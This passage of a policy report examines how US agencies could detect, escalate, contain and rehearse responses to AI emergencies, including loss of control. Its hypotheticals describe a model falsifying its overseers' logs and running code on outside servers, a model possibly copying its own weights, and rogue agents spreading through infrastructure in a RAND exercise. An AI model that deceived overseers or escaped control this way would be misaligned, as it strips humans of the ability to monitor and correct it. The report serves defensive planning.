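The executive order of June 2, 2026 shows how easily agencies can end up with overlapping responsibilities. It put the Treasury, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and protects military networks, in charge of a voluntary scheme for frontier models. The NSA will use a secret benchmark to decide which models qualify, according to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*. As a result, CAISI runs unclassified tests while the NSA monitors the same companies through a different programme. The order explicitly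 creates no power to license models or approve them before release.

| Design | Expertise in AI | Legal power | Access to the president | Budget needed | Chance of outlasting a president |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency unit in the White House | Mostly borrowed | None of its own | Direct | Small | Poor |
| CAISI and a working group | Good, if CAISI has the money | None of its own | Through the working group | $59.2 million a year for CAISI | Fair |
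| New agency | Slow to build | Whatever Congress grants | Depends on its rank | Large | Good |
| A lead for each kind of crisis | Weak outside each agency's field | Existing powers only | Through department heads | Small | Good |

The design from Egan and colleagues is the best starting point because it puts expertise and coordination in the offices best suited to them. It still needs a list of which departments would give each kind of order. Existing agencies can fill part of that list now, and bills before Congress would fill more by giving DHS or the Commerce Department power to stop an AI system. Building a new agency makes sense only if the government has several years before it needs one.

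### Who receives incident reports

A lead agency can respond only to incidents it knows about. Caroline Jeanmarie of The Future Society told Bloomberg Government that the US government typically learns of AI failures from the media (*Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, 2025). California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act now provide for reports to public authorities, but none of those authorities would run an American emergency response.

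| Law | Who reports to whom | Deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if death or serious injury is imminent | January 1, 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers to an office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | January 1, 2027 |
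| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems to the market surveillance authority of the country concerned | 15 days, 10 after a death, 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | August 2, 2026, with the caveat below |

EU legislators agreed in May 2026 to postpone the main rules for high-risk systems until December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 73 will have little practical effect before then. Article 55 of the same law matters more for frontier AI. Since August 2025, it has required companies with the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay".

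These laws mainly produce information. California's office must set up a way to receive reports and, from 2027, publish anonymised summaries. The office may pass reports to the federal government but does not have to, and the law gives it no power to stop a model. New York's reports will go to a department whose main work is supervising banks and insurers. Article 73 comes closer to requiring a response, since the national authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of hearing about an incident, though that could easily be too long in an emergency.

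The definitions also leave gaps. SB 53 counts the theft of model weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. The law might not require a developer to report that it caught a foreign intelligence service copying its weights, even though this is one of the emergencies planners worry about most.

Ortega would close this gap by requiring developers to write a "national security case", a structured argument that a model is not dangerous, before publishing the model. Any event that weakened a claim in the argument would be a reportable incident, even if it hurt no one. But the scheme covers only models already in public use. It would not have covered the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face if the models involved were still internal, and many of the loss-of-control scenarios also begin inside a company.

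Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Bloomberg Government that wider, sweeping reporting requirements would burden developers, yield little useful information and possibly expose companies to lawsuits. Jeanmarie replied that a company with a record of reporting and fixing problems would find it easier to show in court that it had acted reasonably. The legal advice that Egan and colleagues describe suggests that Thierer is right that companies fear lawsuits, however the courts would rule. Thierer and Jeanmarie both favour a narrow duty to report the most serious incidents, which is the duty that matters for emergencies.

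### A report on a Friday night

Suppose that at 9 p.m. on a Friday, a developer in San Francisco discovers that a model it uses internally has been falsifying the logs its overseers rely on. The model has also started running programs on a small hosting company's servers in Virginia. Nobody is hurt. SB 53 covers this kind of deception if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and the developer has 15 days to report it. Its lawyers decide to report at once.

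The report reaches the duty staff of California's Office of Emergency Services, who are used to handling earthquakes and wildfires. They can alert the governor's advisers and the state's cybersecurity specialists, but they have no power to order a company in Virginia to disconnect its servers. They may send the report to Washington, but under SB 53 they must first consider trade secrets and national security, which probably means consulting a lawyer.

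The next problem is deciding which agency to call. CAISI's staff are the most likely to understand the logs, but the centre has no emergency role. CISA answers calls at all hours and can advise the hosting company, but its emergency directives bind only civilian federal agencies and the firms that run systems for them. The FBI can ask a judge for a warrant to seize the servers if it can show evidence of a crime, which may be difficult when the suspect is a program and its owner made the complaint. The Commerce Department can use export controls to restrict who gets access to a model, but these controls were not designed to remove one from a server in the United States.

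The hosting company may agree to cut the servers off, which could end the emergency the same day without a government order. Federal powers become necessary if the company refuses, can't be reached, or can't disconnect the servers without also taking a hospital offline. By then, officials in several agencies may each know part of what is happening, with none of them responsible for the decision.

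The proposed designs would help at different points in the response. An emergency unit would inform the national security adviser quickly, but would still have to find an agency able to act. If each kind of crisis had its own lead agency, CISA and the FBI might spend the first hours deciding whether the incident was an intrusion, a crime or something else. Under Egan and colleagues' proposal, CAISI would assess the logs while the working group brought in the FBI and the Justice Department. This sequence is the most promising, provided CAISI has staff on call at weekends. Ortega's agency would not receive a mandatory report, because the model is not in public use.

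California and the federal government could fix much of this without a new law. They could agree in advance that the state will forward urgent reports to a single federal desk within an hour, and the White House could name the official who decides what happens next. The power to compel the hosting company to act is harder to arrange, because only Congress can grant it where existing law does not.

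## What a response playbook contains

Once a government has chosen who is in charge of an AI emergency, that official needs to know the options, and everyone else needs to know what to do first. Proposals usually call either kind of document that explains this a playbook. Egan and colleagues call a guide to the government's powers a policy playbook and a set of operational steps an incident response playbook.

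### Two kinds of playbook

Policy playbooks are for senior officials who may have to change the rules quickly. Suppose government testers find that a new model can carry out large cyberattacks on its own. The playbook would list ways to limit access to the model, from a request to the developer up to export controls and emergency statutes, and name the officials who must approve each one. It could also describe possible side effects, such as the worldwide shutdown that followed the export order of June 2026.

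Incident response playbooks are for the people who do the technical work. CISA published two for civilian federal agencies in 2021, and according to SecurityWeek they provide standard procedures for dealing with incidents and vulnerabilities. One covers break-ins, and the other covers software flaws that attackers are already exploiting. An agency that finds an intruder in its email system can use the first to work out which machines the intruder has reached, isolate them and get the service running again.

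An AI emergency would probably call for both an incident playbook and a policy playbook. A technician may know from the incident playbook that certain machines have to come offline, but if the company that owns them refuses, officials need the policy playbook to see whether anyone can order it to comply. Outsiders can't easily tell how much work on a policy playbook has been done. Egan and colleagues think agencies may already be doing some of it, and they expect parts of any such playbook to be classified.

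### What the AI Action Plan ordered

The incident response provisions of the White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan mostly concern operational playbooks. The plan directs DHS, CAISI and other agencies to update CISA's playbooks to cover AI. According to R Street Institute's *Cyber and National Security Implications of America's AI Action Plan*, the update would require agencies' security chiefs to coordinate with their AI chiefs, their privacy officials and CAISI, and agencies would then revise their own playbooks to match. NIST is to work with industry so that standards, response frameworks and response teams' equipment cover AI. Cybersecurity Dive quotes the plan's example of such equipment, "fly-away kits", the portable tools that responders take to a site. DHS is also supposed to set up an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, where critical infrastructure operators would exchange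 threat warnings.

By December 2026 these orders had produced much preparatory work but few finished documents. CISA does not appear to have published the AI update of its playbooks. The AI playbook it released in January 2025, six months before the Action Plan, is a guide to voluntary information sharing (CISA, 2025). It covers how companies can report attacks on AI systems, what protections their information gets and what CISA does with it. In November 2025, Egan and colleagues were still urging DHS to get the new sharing centre running.

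CISA has also had less capacity to do this work. *CISA promises proactive defense in new strategic plan* (Geller, 2026) described the agency in October 2026 as still recovering from major workforce cuts. Much of its work in 2026 concerned hackers, including those who use AI. In June it ordered federal agencies to fix the most dangerous software flaws within three days, because AI now helps attackers find and exploit them (Nextgov, *CISA directive revamps how agencies prioritize vulnerable systems*, 2026). In November it expanded its incident report form, while a rule that would make some reports mandatory was still awaiting White House review (Mascellino, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, 2026). Neither the order nor the form helps an official decide what to do about a dangerous model.

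NIST had gone no further than a workshop on May 14, 2026, where it promised to present a high-level roadmap. At the workshop, Raunak and Cihon proposed dividing AI incidents into attacks on AI systems, such as model theft, and harm from misuse or malfunction. NIST and CAISI planned to update existing cybersecurity practice for the attacks and to write new recommendations for misuse and malfunction. Japan's AI Safety Institute also presented its own extension of cyber incident response to AI systems, in Nimura's *AI-IRS* (2026). Another NIST document, which applies the agency's cybersecurity framework to AI, was a preliminary draft in January 2026, according to Megas, Cuthill and colleagues' *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop*.

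Misuse and malfunction need the most new work, because responders already know how to deal with an intruder. In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, studied 169 AI incidents that became public between 1988 and 2021. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) reports that 95 percent were unintentional, so a response team that began by looking for an attacker would usually have found none. The causes included discrimination and user error, so most of these incidents were probably not emergencies, and all of them predate today's models.

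In a 2025 article, *AI Incidents Are Rising*, The Future Society called on the federal government to fill these gaps. CISA's experience supports this advice. In July 2026 the agency revealed that it had written its playbook for a security incident during the incident, and admitted it had "missed" the chance to prepare one earlier, according to *US cyber agency CISA had to build its incident playbook* (kamal, 2026), a repost of a news story.

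### From detection to review

CISA's draft update of the *National Cyber Incident Response Plan*, released in December 2024, separates detection from response. During detection, staff monitor and analyse events to decide whether an incident is significant, according to SecurityWeek. Under the plan, response includes containing the incident, removing its cause and recovering from it, along with police and intelligence work to find the culprits. A plan for an AI emergency needs the same parts, plus a trigger that starts the response, a route for escalating the problem and a review at the end.

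RAND published two studies in 2025 on planning responses to AI loss of control. Somani and colleagues looked for gaps in detection, escalation and containment. *The Case for AI Loss of Control Response Planning*, by Boudreaux, Vermeer and colleagues, argues that such planning is urgent and focuses on the institutions and governance it requires, according to Gruetzemacher's *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026).

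Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) note in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* that detection depends heavily on the companies, which have the least incentive to report a danger. Somani and colleagues add that current methods rely on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little independent checking, and that a model may behave differently during testing. They recommend that governments track computing resources better and protect whistleblowers, which would give officials some sources of information outside the companies' management.

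Observers need to know what to look for, but experts do not agree on the best warning signs. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes seven, including scheming, manipulation and deception. These categories are reasonable for research, but a playbook has to turn them into specific observations that staff on duty can check and report. "Deception" could mean almost anything from a wrong answer to an attempted escape, so a playbook could instead list a sign such as "the model's logs do not match the programs it ran".

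The lack of agreed signs is probably one reason Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold for declaring an emergency. Officials cannot set a threshold until they know what to measure. The study also found that companies' safety frameworks approach escalation inconsistently, so a government has no common industry practice to adopt.

Gomez and colleagues offer the most concrete set of criteria. They designed it for deciding when an incident needs an international response, but much of it would work in a national plan. Three events would trigger escalation immediately, without any confirmed harm:

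- a model helps someone with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- model weights leave the developer's control
- the developer loses control of the model

The precedent for a single-event trigger is a World Health Organization rule that requires countries to report even one case of smallpox. Gomez and colleagues would allow such triggers only where there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and nobody can see both the dangerous event and its consequences. For lesser events, they consider the type and severity of the harm, whether it is spreading across borders, and whether several small incidents share a cause.

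The researchers tried the criteria on ten cases. Five warranted escalation, two a lower-level alert and three no international response. A state-sponsored spying campaign that used Anthropic's Claude Code met an immediate trigger. An alleged plot to use the poison ricin did not qualify, because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. A national plan should not wait for that confirmation. The researchers were applying their own criteria and acknowledge that other assessors might have reached different answers.

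They also left out intent, because responders can rarely tell at the start whether somebody meant to cause an incident. The health rules apply to an outbreak whether it is natural or deliberate, and national planners should take the same approach. If model weights have left a company's network, the first few calls are the same whether a spy took them or the model copied itself.

Once the plan is triggered, it has to get the problem to somebody with enough authority. The draft cyber plan includes a six-level severity scale, which Matthews describes in *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack*. It runs from white, for an unconfirmed or insignificant incident, to black, for an imminent threat to essential infrastructure, government stability or American lives. A duty officer can use such a scale to decide how far up to send a report. But like the OECD's grades, it could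 rank the theft of model weights too low.

Senior officials also need the right facts when the report arrives. *CISA outlines internal plan to swiftly address cyber, infrastructure threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in November CISA gave its staff guidance on what senior officials need to know about major risks, national preparedness and the agency's ability to respond. An AI version would include what the model can do, where it is running and who can stop it. In the worst cases the decision would go to cabinet members. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND crisis simulation in which players took those roles.

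Containment often has to begin before anyone knows why an AI system failed. Brennen notes that finding the cause can take weeks, and recommends that every system have a short-term containment plan before deployment. The plan would cover what to do with the system in the meantime, such as running it with fewer permissions or taking it offline. Brennen also wants guidance on when to keep watching a system and when to interrupt it. Watching may reveal how far the problem has spread, but it gives the system or the attacker more time. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices. That risk is a good reason to make interruption the default when the officials in charge cannot be reached or cannot agree.

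Before lifting the restrictions, responders have to remove the threat, which Gruetzemacher calls "threat neutralization". If they reconnect a network while a copy of the system is still on it, they will have to contain it again. Gruetzemacher suggests bringing machines back in a restricted "safe mode" for checks before returning them to normal service. Recovery also means repairing whatever the containment broke. A hospital that lost its records system when officials cut a network needs help even if the AI never reached it.

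A review should then establish what happened and change the plan. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* also rates countries on whether they publish investigations or make improvements after incidents. The closest American precedent is the Cyber Safety Review Board, an advisory group of officials and company experts. After Chinese state-backed hackers got into US government email accounts through Microsoft's cloud in 2023, the board found that the company's security culture was inadequate. Microsoft had at first given the wrong cause for the breach. But the board's members were part-time, and it could not compel companies to provide information. The board completed only three major investigations before the Trump administration dismissed its members in early 2025. Egan and colleagues propose an AI Security Review Board with full-time members, subpoena power and some protection from liability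 for companies that cooperate.

### When regaining control may be impossible

All of this assumes that a response can work. Gruetzemacher starts from the 2026 International AI Safety Report's definition of loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". The government needs a response plan for the extremely costly cases, but no plan can help once regaining control is impossible, when only earlier work to prevent that situation could have been useful.

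For serious cases, Gruetzemacher separates adversarial loss of control, in which an AI system deliberately works against human control, from accidental loss of control. Accidents include AI systems that interact too fast for people to oversee and a society that has become too dependent on AI to switch it off. Accidents need circuit breakers, automatic cut-offs like those that halt stock trading in a crash or shut down a nuclear reactor, which operators can reset once the problem has stopped. An adversarial system adapts, so officials have to authorise each step against it and keep the measure in place until they confirm that the threat is gone.

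The measures also depend on severity:

| Class | Scale of the restrictions | Against an adversarial system | Against an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No more than a single data centre | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, AI countermeasures | Automatic kill switches, isolated test environments, human checkpoints |
| 1 | Significant limits on critical infrastructure | Network shutdowns, denial of computing power, international response | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, division of national networks |
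| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure | Shutdown of power and production | Shutdowns in several countries at once, separation of infrastructure across borders |

Gruetzemacher recommends choosing a measure that would cause roughly as much damage as the incident. Class 2 measures would probably harm billions of people by disrupting food, water and medical care, so Gruetzemacher reserves them for when humanity is about to lose control altogether.

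Where no response would be possible, planners can look for engineering changes that would make one possible, even if extremely damaging, so that a response plan becomes useful again. Robots could need regular authorisation from a system that people control, with the check built into the hardware so that software cannot override it. Large power stations could keep a physical off switch that nobody can bypass over a network. Gruetzemacher also wants stronger supplies of food and medicine, partly because leaders are more likely to order a drastic shutdown if they expect the population to survive it.

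The taxonomy is most useful for showing that a plan needs different kinds of response and that some work must be done before an emergency. It is less useful for choosing a response in the first hours, because officials will rarely know whether they face an adversary or an accident, and Gruetzemacher's framework does not cover detection or verification. Class 0 also includes events that a developer could easily stop without help, which seems inconsistent with a definition limited to cases where regaining control is extremely costly. Gruetzemacher calls the engineering work politically tractable but concedes that it would take significant resources and that it is unclear which organisation could manage it.

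*The Loss of Control Playbook* avoids some of these problems by combining response plans with rules on deployment, testing before release and continuous monitoring, so less depends on officials diagnosing a crisis correctly after it begins.

### An unreleased model on rented computers

Mengesha and colleagues used the example of an unreleased model on rented cloud computers to show what preparation involves, and the same example can illustrate each part of a plan. Suppose that on a Monday morning a cloud provider's fraud team notices that a new customer has rented several hundred AI chips with a stolen credit card. The team can see that the chips are busy, but not what they are running. A security engineer at the model's developer has found that a large file left the company's network over the weekend, but neither company knows what the other has seen.

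The plan should first bring these observations together. If both companies have the number of the same government desk and instructions to report such things to it, the desk can connect the two reports that morning. With the provider's help, the developer then confirms that the machines are running its unreleased model, which triggers the response. Nobody has to show that the model has done any harm, or find out whether a thief or the model itself rented the machines.

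The developer owns the model, the provider owns the machines, and the government is responsible for protecting the public, so each could now claim authority over the response. A playbook should give each of them a task and specify who settles disagreements. The developer reports what the model can do and whether its safeguards are still in place. The provider preserves its records and looks for related accounts. A named official in the lead agency decides on the government's response, with advice from CAISI on how dangerous the model is.

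That official has to consult several organisations. The FBI will want evidence, and intelligence agencies may know whether a foreign state has been targeting the developer. The provider has to explain which other customers would lose service if it isolated part of the data centre. If some of the machines are abroad, the official also has to involve another government. The plan should limit these consultations to about an hour, after which the official decides with whatever information is available.

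The hardest decision will probably be whether to cut the machines off at once or watch them for a day to trace other copies of the model. A sensible default is to block their outside connections and preserve the evidence, unless investigators can show that watching is safe. The official would lose some intelligence but prevent the model from spreading during that day.

This may require no special legal power, because the customer used a stolen card and the provider can probably suspend the account under its own terms of service. Legal compulsion becomes necessary if the model also turns up at a second provider that refuses to act. The policy playbook should already specify whether any statute covers that case, and whom to ask if none does. The response would by then also extend beyond a single data centre, which would probably move it from Gruetzemacher's Class 0 to Class 1.

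Before normal service resumes, the provider rebuilds the machines and the developer replaces any passwords or keys that the model or a thief could have seen. Both companies keep looking for further copies, because failing to find any does not prove that none exist. If investigators learn that a thief has already moved the weights to computers in an uncooperative country, containment has failed, and the government's best remaining option may be to help hospitals, banks and power companies defend themselves against what the model can do. Anthropic's early access programme for Mythos Preview is a possible template for this.

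In the weeks that follow, reviewers would want to know why the file left the network without setting off an alarm, and how long the fraud team waited before calling. They might find that the team treated the stolen card as an ordinary billing matter for most of the morning. In that case, the provider should make a small change to its instructions, telling staff to call the government desk when an unknown customer rents that many AI chips.

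### Keeping a plan up to date

Critics can object that any such playbook will be out of date before anyone needs it. The national cyber plan supports this objection because it went eight years without a substantive revision. The plan is older than CISA, the agency now responsible for keeping it current, according to Federal News Network's *CISA lays out how agencies, industry should respond to major cyber incidents*. The 2023 National Cybersecurity Strategy called for an update, and public comment on the draft closed in February 2025, but Matthews was still describing the update as a draft in late November 2026. In the draft, CISA promises to revise the plan on a regular cycle, but it may not keep to that schedule given how long this revision has taken.

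AI plans could become outdated much faster. A playbook from June 2026 that listed Chris Fall at CAISI as the person for officials to call would by now have the wrong person and the wrong name for the centre. Its technical advice might also be wrong if it relied on models being unable to do something they can now do.

But an old plan can still be useful. The government's coordination arrangements for cyber incidents also date from 2016, and officials used them in the SolarWinds response four years later. NIST did not revise its guide to incident response between 2012 and 2025, according to the history in Nelson's *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (2026). General steps, such as containing a problem before restoring service, change far less often than contact details, legal powers and assumptions about what models can do.

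Planners can therefore keep the roles and the order of steps in a short main document and put everything that changes quickly into annexes. One office should own the annexes and check them on fixed dates, as well as after any major model release or change in the law. Brennen's list of what a response policy should cover includes who will revise it. *Planning for Significant Cyber Incidents* (Kotila, Hodgson and colleagues, 2022) treats exercises, lessons learned and regular updates as part of putting a contingency plan into use. Some of this upkeep costs almost nothing, such as having an official ring every number in the playbook once a month to see who answers.

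## Exercises that test the plans

Calling every phone number in a playbook tests one small part of a plan. To test more, governments and think tanks mostly use tabletop exercises, which are cheap to run because participants only have to talk.

### How a tabletop exercise works

A facilitator describes the start of a fictional crisis and asks the players, who may be stand-ins for the real officials, what they would do. The facilitator then adds new facts, usually bad news, and the players have to reconsider their response. Notetakers record the discussion, and the organisers use their notes to write an after-action report on what went wrong and what should change.

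Suppose the crisis is a dangerous model running on a cloud provider's machines. One player says the government would order the provider to disconnect the machines, and a lawyer asks which statute allows that. If nobody knows, the organisers have found a missing legal power. If the CISA and FBI players each assume the other agency will call the provider, the organisers have found an unclear role. Slow communication is harder to spot because everyone is in the same room. The players may realise that nobody has the provider's after-hours phone number, but they can't learn how long the call would take.

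An operational drill can answer that question, because people carry out the steps. For example, an official might call the provider at 2 a.m., the night shift would check that the order is genuine, and an engineer would disconnect some machines set aside for the test. Drills take more work and need the company's cooperation. Some measures, such as shutting down a power grid, are too harmful to carry out in a drill. The AI exercises described below were all discussions or games.

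### RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario

RAND's "Day After AGI" series provides one of the fullest public accounts of an AI emergency exercise. Many people define AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person. Each exercise lasts two hours, has 10 to 16 players and is set 12 to 18 months in the future.

Smith and colleagues ran the Robot Insurgency scenario four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. The players acted as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a security crisis, and the facilitator played the national security adviser. At the start, the players learned that a huge cyberattack had hit self-driving cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems. The attack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries were reporting similar attacks,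 and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack. The agents were spreading through computer systems worldwide and had begun taking over factories.

Smith and colleagues count 17 current or former government officials among the 50 players. The other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. All 11 players in the last run were officials, compared with 6 of the 39 in the first three. The officials included former deputy secretaries and were invited from departments including State, Treasury, Commerce and War (the renamed Defense Department). Homeland Security and Justice are not on the list, although the national cyber plan gives both leading roles. Some of the former officials may have worked in those departments.

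In the first turn, the players' advice depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prevent Chinese action in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, the players wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help immediately to lock down networks. Because the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help, the players looked for steps that made sense whoever the attacker was, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of military communications.

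In every run they also wanted to shut down infected machines, but they doubted that the government could do it. They did not know which systems were most at risk, so they used Homeland Security's list of critical infrastructure sectors, which covers whole industries and is of little help in deciding what to shut down first. They also noted that many of the robots might be imported, in which case officials would need help from foreign manufacturers.

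Once they knew about the rogue agents, the players wanted to attack them but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics. In one run, players pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the phone and data networks that any response would depend on. In two runs, some players thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared this would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

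The recommendations mostly record what the players asked for. The players prioritised a way to analyse AI systems and cyberattacks quickly, more resilient infrastructure with backups, and a detailed plan for finding, tracking and shutting down compromised machines. Smith and colleagues also list five playbooks worth developing, including one on rules of engagement for an AI adversary. They present all of these as areas for further research and investment, because nobody has yet tested whether they would help.

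The main finding, that the government needs to identify an attacker quickly, is partly a product of the scenario, in which players had to decide how to respond without knowing who the attacker was. The conflict between the possible responses is a more useful result, because it would cause trouble in any real attack with an unknown source. The report describes themes across the four runs but not each group's final advice to the president, so readers can't tell whether the group of officials chose differently from the groups made up mostly of analysts.

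### Other scenarios and a European version

Smith also co-wrote reports on two other scenarios in the series. In Two Moonshots, China starts a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months, and an American company announces that it has already built AGI and asks for government support. Over six runs, Smith and colleagues found that the players' advice depended on how much time they thought the government had. Players who thought the first country to build AGI would gain a decisive lead wanted to act aggressively, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures.

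The Viral Uplift scenario begins when an AI-designed virus is accidentally released and causes a pandemic, while several states and other groups race to build similar weapons. In April 2026 Smith and colleagues reported on ten runs of the scenario with 119 participants. The players' top request was better biological surveillance and early warning. They were divided over whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people likely to misuse them.

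Senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France have taken part in a scenario that uses the same method. RAND Europe developed the scenario with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute. In each session, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model whose developer the government had publicly backed and funded, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, another developer released an equally capable model with few safeguards and published its weights, so the government's influence over FlowGPT's developer no longer helped much.

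*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that officials in the exercises spent time debating whether they were in a national crisis, because they had no agreed threshold for one. They relied on whatever the developer chose to tell them about the model. They also had no baseline assessment of how exposed their countries' infrastructure was, so they could not decide what to protect first. International negotiations moved too slowly to help during the crisis.

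All the players in these sessions were senior officials, so the sessions are better evidence about governments than most of the Robot Insurgency runs. Somani and colleagues, using a different method, also found the lack of a threshold when they looked for gaps in planning for loss of control.

### Exercises that governments have run

In June 2024, CISA held the first US government tabletop exercise with companies on AI security incidents. According to CISA, more than 50 experts spent four hours at a Microsoft office in Virginia working through an incident involving an AI-enabled system. The news site CyberScoop reported that 15 companies and several foreign cyber agencies took part. Participants said that an attack on an AI system would require a different response playbook from an ordinary hack, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024).

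A second exercise tested a draft of the information-sharing playbook that CISA released in January 2025. The players came from AI companies and from critical infrastructure operators that were starting to use AI. Planning exercises should work this way, with the people who would use a plan trying it before it is final. But an exercise about information sharing could show little about whether the government can stop a dangerous model. Outsiders also can't tell what the exercise changed. In September 2025, the page for CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* had only one exercise document, the first scenario.

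The Army's exercise at the Pentagon on April 27, 2026 was closer to a search for products than a test of an emergency plan. For half a day, 14 senior cybersecurity executives from companies including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI worked through a scenario in which an adversary in a future Indo-Pacific crisis used AI to attack Army networks faster than human defenders could respond. Their task was to identify existing AI tools that the Army could adopt, and the Army hoped to start trying out promising ones within 30 to 90 days. The commander of Army Cyber Command came away with 19 points to work on, but the Army's announcement, *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026), does not list them.

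Members of two House committees also took part in an exercise on July 21, 2026, playing the US government in a crisis over Taiwan. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran the game, and an AI agent trained on Chinese military doctrine and more than 150 past cyber operations played Beijing. Each side divided a limited supply of tokens among ten targets, including ports, railways and the software that schedules cargo. The lawmakers spread their defences widely, while the agent concentrated on weak points. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes disruptions of three to five days at West Coast ports, though that figure presumably reflects the designers' assumptions. The organisers asked reporters to leave before play began so that the lawmakers could speak freely, according to Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war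 game* (2026). Legislators would decide what powers the people responding to such an attack had, though they would not run the response themselves. Some bills in Congress would require the government to hold exercises.

Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, and CIGI, a Canadian think tank, co-hosted a full day of AI scenarios in spring 2025 with people from government, universities and business. CIGI published the results as *AI National Security Scenarios*. Britain recently held its largest ever national pandemic exercise, according to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026). It is less clear what the British government has rehearsed for AI. When a member of Parliament asked how departments coordinate their preparations for loss of control of AI, the minister's reply described research at the AI Security Institute and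 did not mention any exercise (Narayan, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

Little is public about the AI companies' own exercises. OpenAI told Curi that its teams "discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios", and Anthropic declined to comment. Industry executives think the most likely disaster is a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water. Most of the exercises described here also involve cyberattacks, so participants have had less practice responding to the theft of model weights, which may do no visible damage for weeks.

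### What the results can prove

Exercises are better at showing that a plan will fail than that it will work, because players at a tabletop are awake, in one room and free to concentrate on a single problem. If they can't say who decides, officials woken at night in different cities will probably do worse. Reaching a sensible decision in two hours shows only that the decision is possible under good conditions.

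The scenario's writer also decides how much warning the players get. Robot Insurgency opens its first meeting after the attack, and a week later an expert tells the players for certain who did it. In a real attack, investigators might still be arguing about who was responsible after a month, or the agents might do irreversible damage within the first day. Two Moonshots begins with a Chinese deadline 12 months away. The writers chose these intervals to produce a useful discussion, so neither scenario is evidence of how much time a government would really have.

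RAND's simulated cabinet meetings also skip the steps that come before a real one. Wasil and colleagues worried about junior officials not knowing whom to tell, but in RAND's exercises the news has already reached senior leaders, and a subject expert is there to explain it. The exercises mostly leave out the duty officers, company engineers and government lawyers who would handle the first hours of an emergency.

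Lists of what players want are also a poor guide to how to spend a limited budget, because players can ask for a new capability without giving up anything else. In Robot Insurgency, for example, nobody had to choose between backup power for hospitals and a team to analyse rogue agents. The lists do show what experienced people would reach for in a crisis, which gives planners a good starting point. One sensible approach is to combine exercises with other evidence, as *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) did by drawing on five exercises, interviews and a literature review.

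Much of the evidence also remains private. In autumn 2025, RAND's Rich Girven counted 52 runs of nine scenarios, and RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the total in the hundreds. The reports on Robot Insurgency, Two Moonshots and Viral Uplift together cover 20 runs. Governments have good reasons for secrecy, since a detailed list of failures would help an attacker and officials may hide their mistakes if they expect them to be published. But governments could publish how many problems an exercise found and how many they had fixed a year later, without describing them.

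### What a better exercise would measure

A more informative exercise would measure response times that planners could compare with the speed of a likely emergency. The most important is the time from the first alert to a lawful order, because it covers detection, escalation, legal advice and the decision. Measuring it requires drills for some steps and tabletop exercises for others.

| What to measure | How to measure it |
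|---|---|
| Time from first alert to an official who can decide | Give a duty desk a fictional report at night, without telling the staff which night |
| Time from there to a lawful order | Have government lawyers draft the order and name the statute, then ask an independent lawyer to check it |
| Time from the order to disconnection | Have a cloud provider verify the order and cut off test machines |
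| Rate of overreaction | Give some groups an ordinary outage that looks like an AI emergency |
| Value of a playbook or capability | Give it to some groups but not others |
| Shortest workable warning time | Run the same scenario with a week's warning, then a day's, then an hour's |

If an exercise shows that the order takes nine hours, and a model could copy itself to another country in one, the government knows its plan will fail and which step to shorten. It might speed up a slow legal check by drafting a template order in advance, and a slow call to the provider just by getting a better phone number. Testing for overreaction matters because a team that practises only on scenarios where the emergency is real may learn to shut systems down whenever it is unsure.

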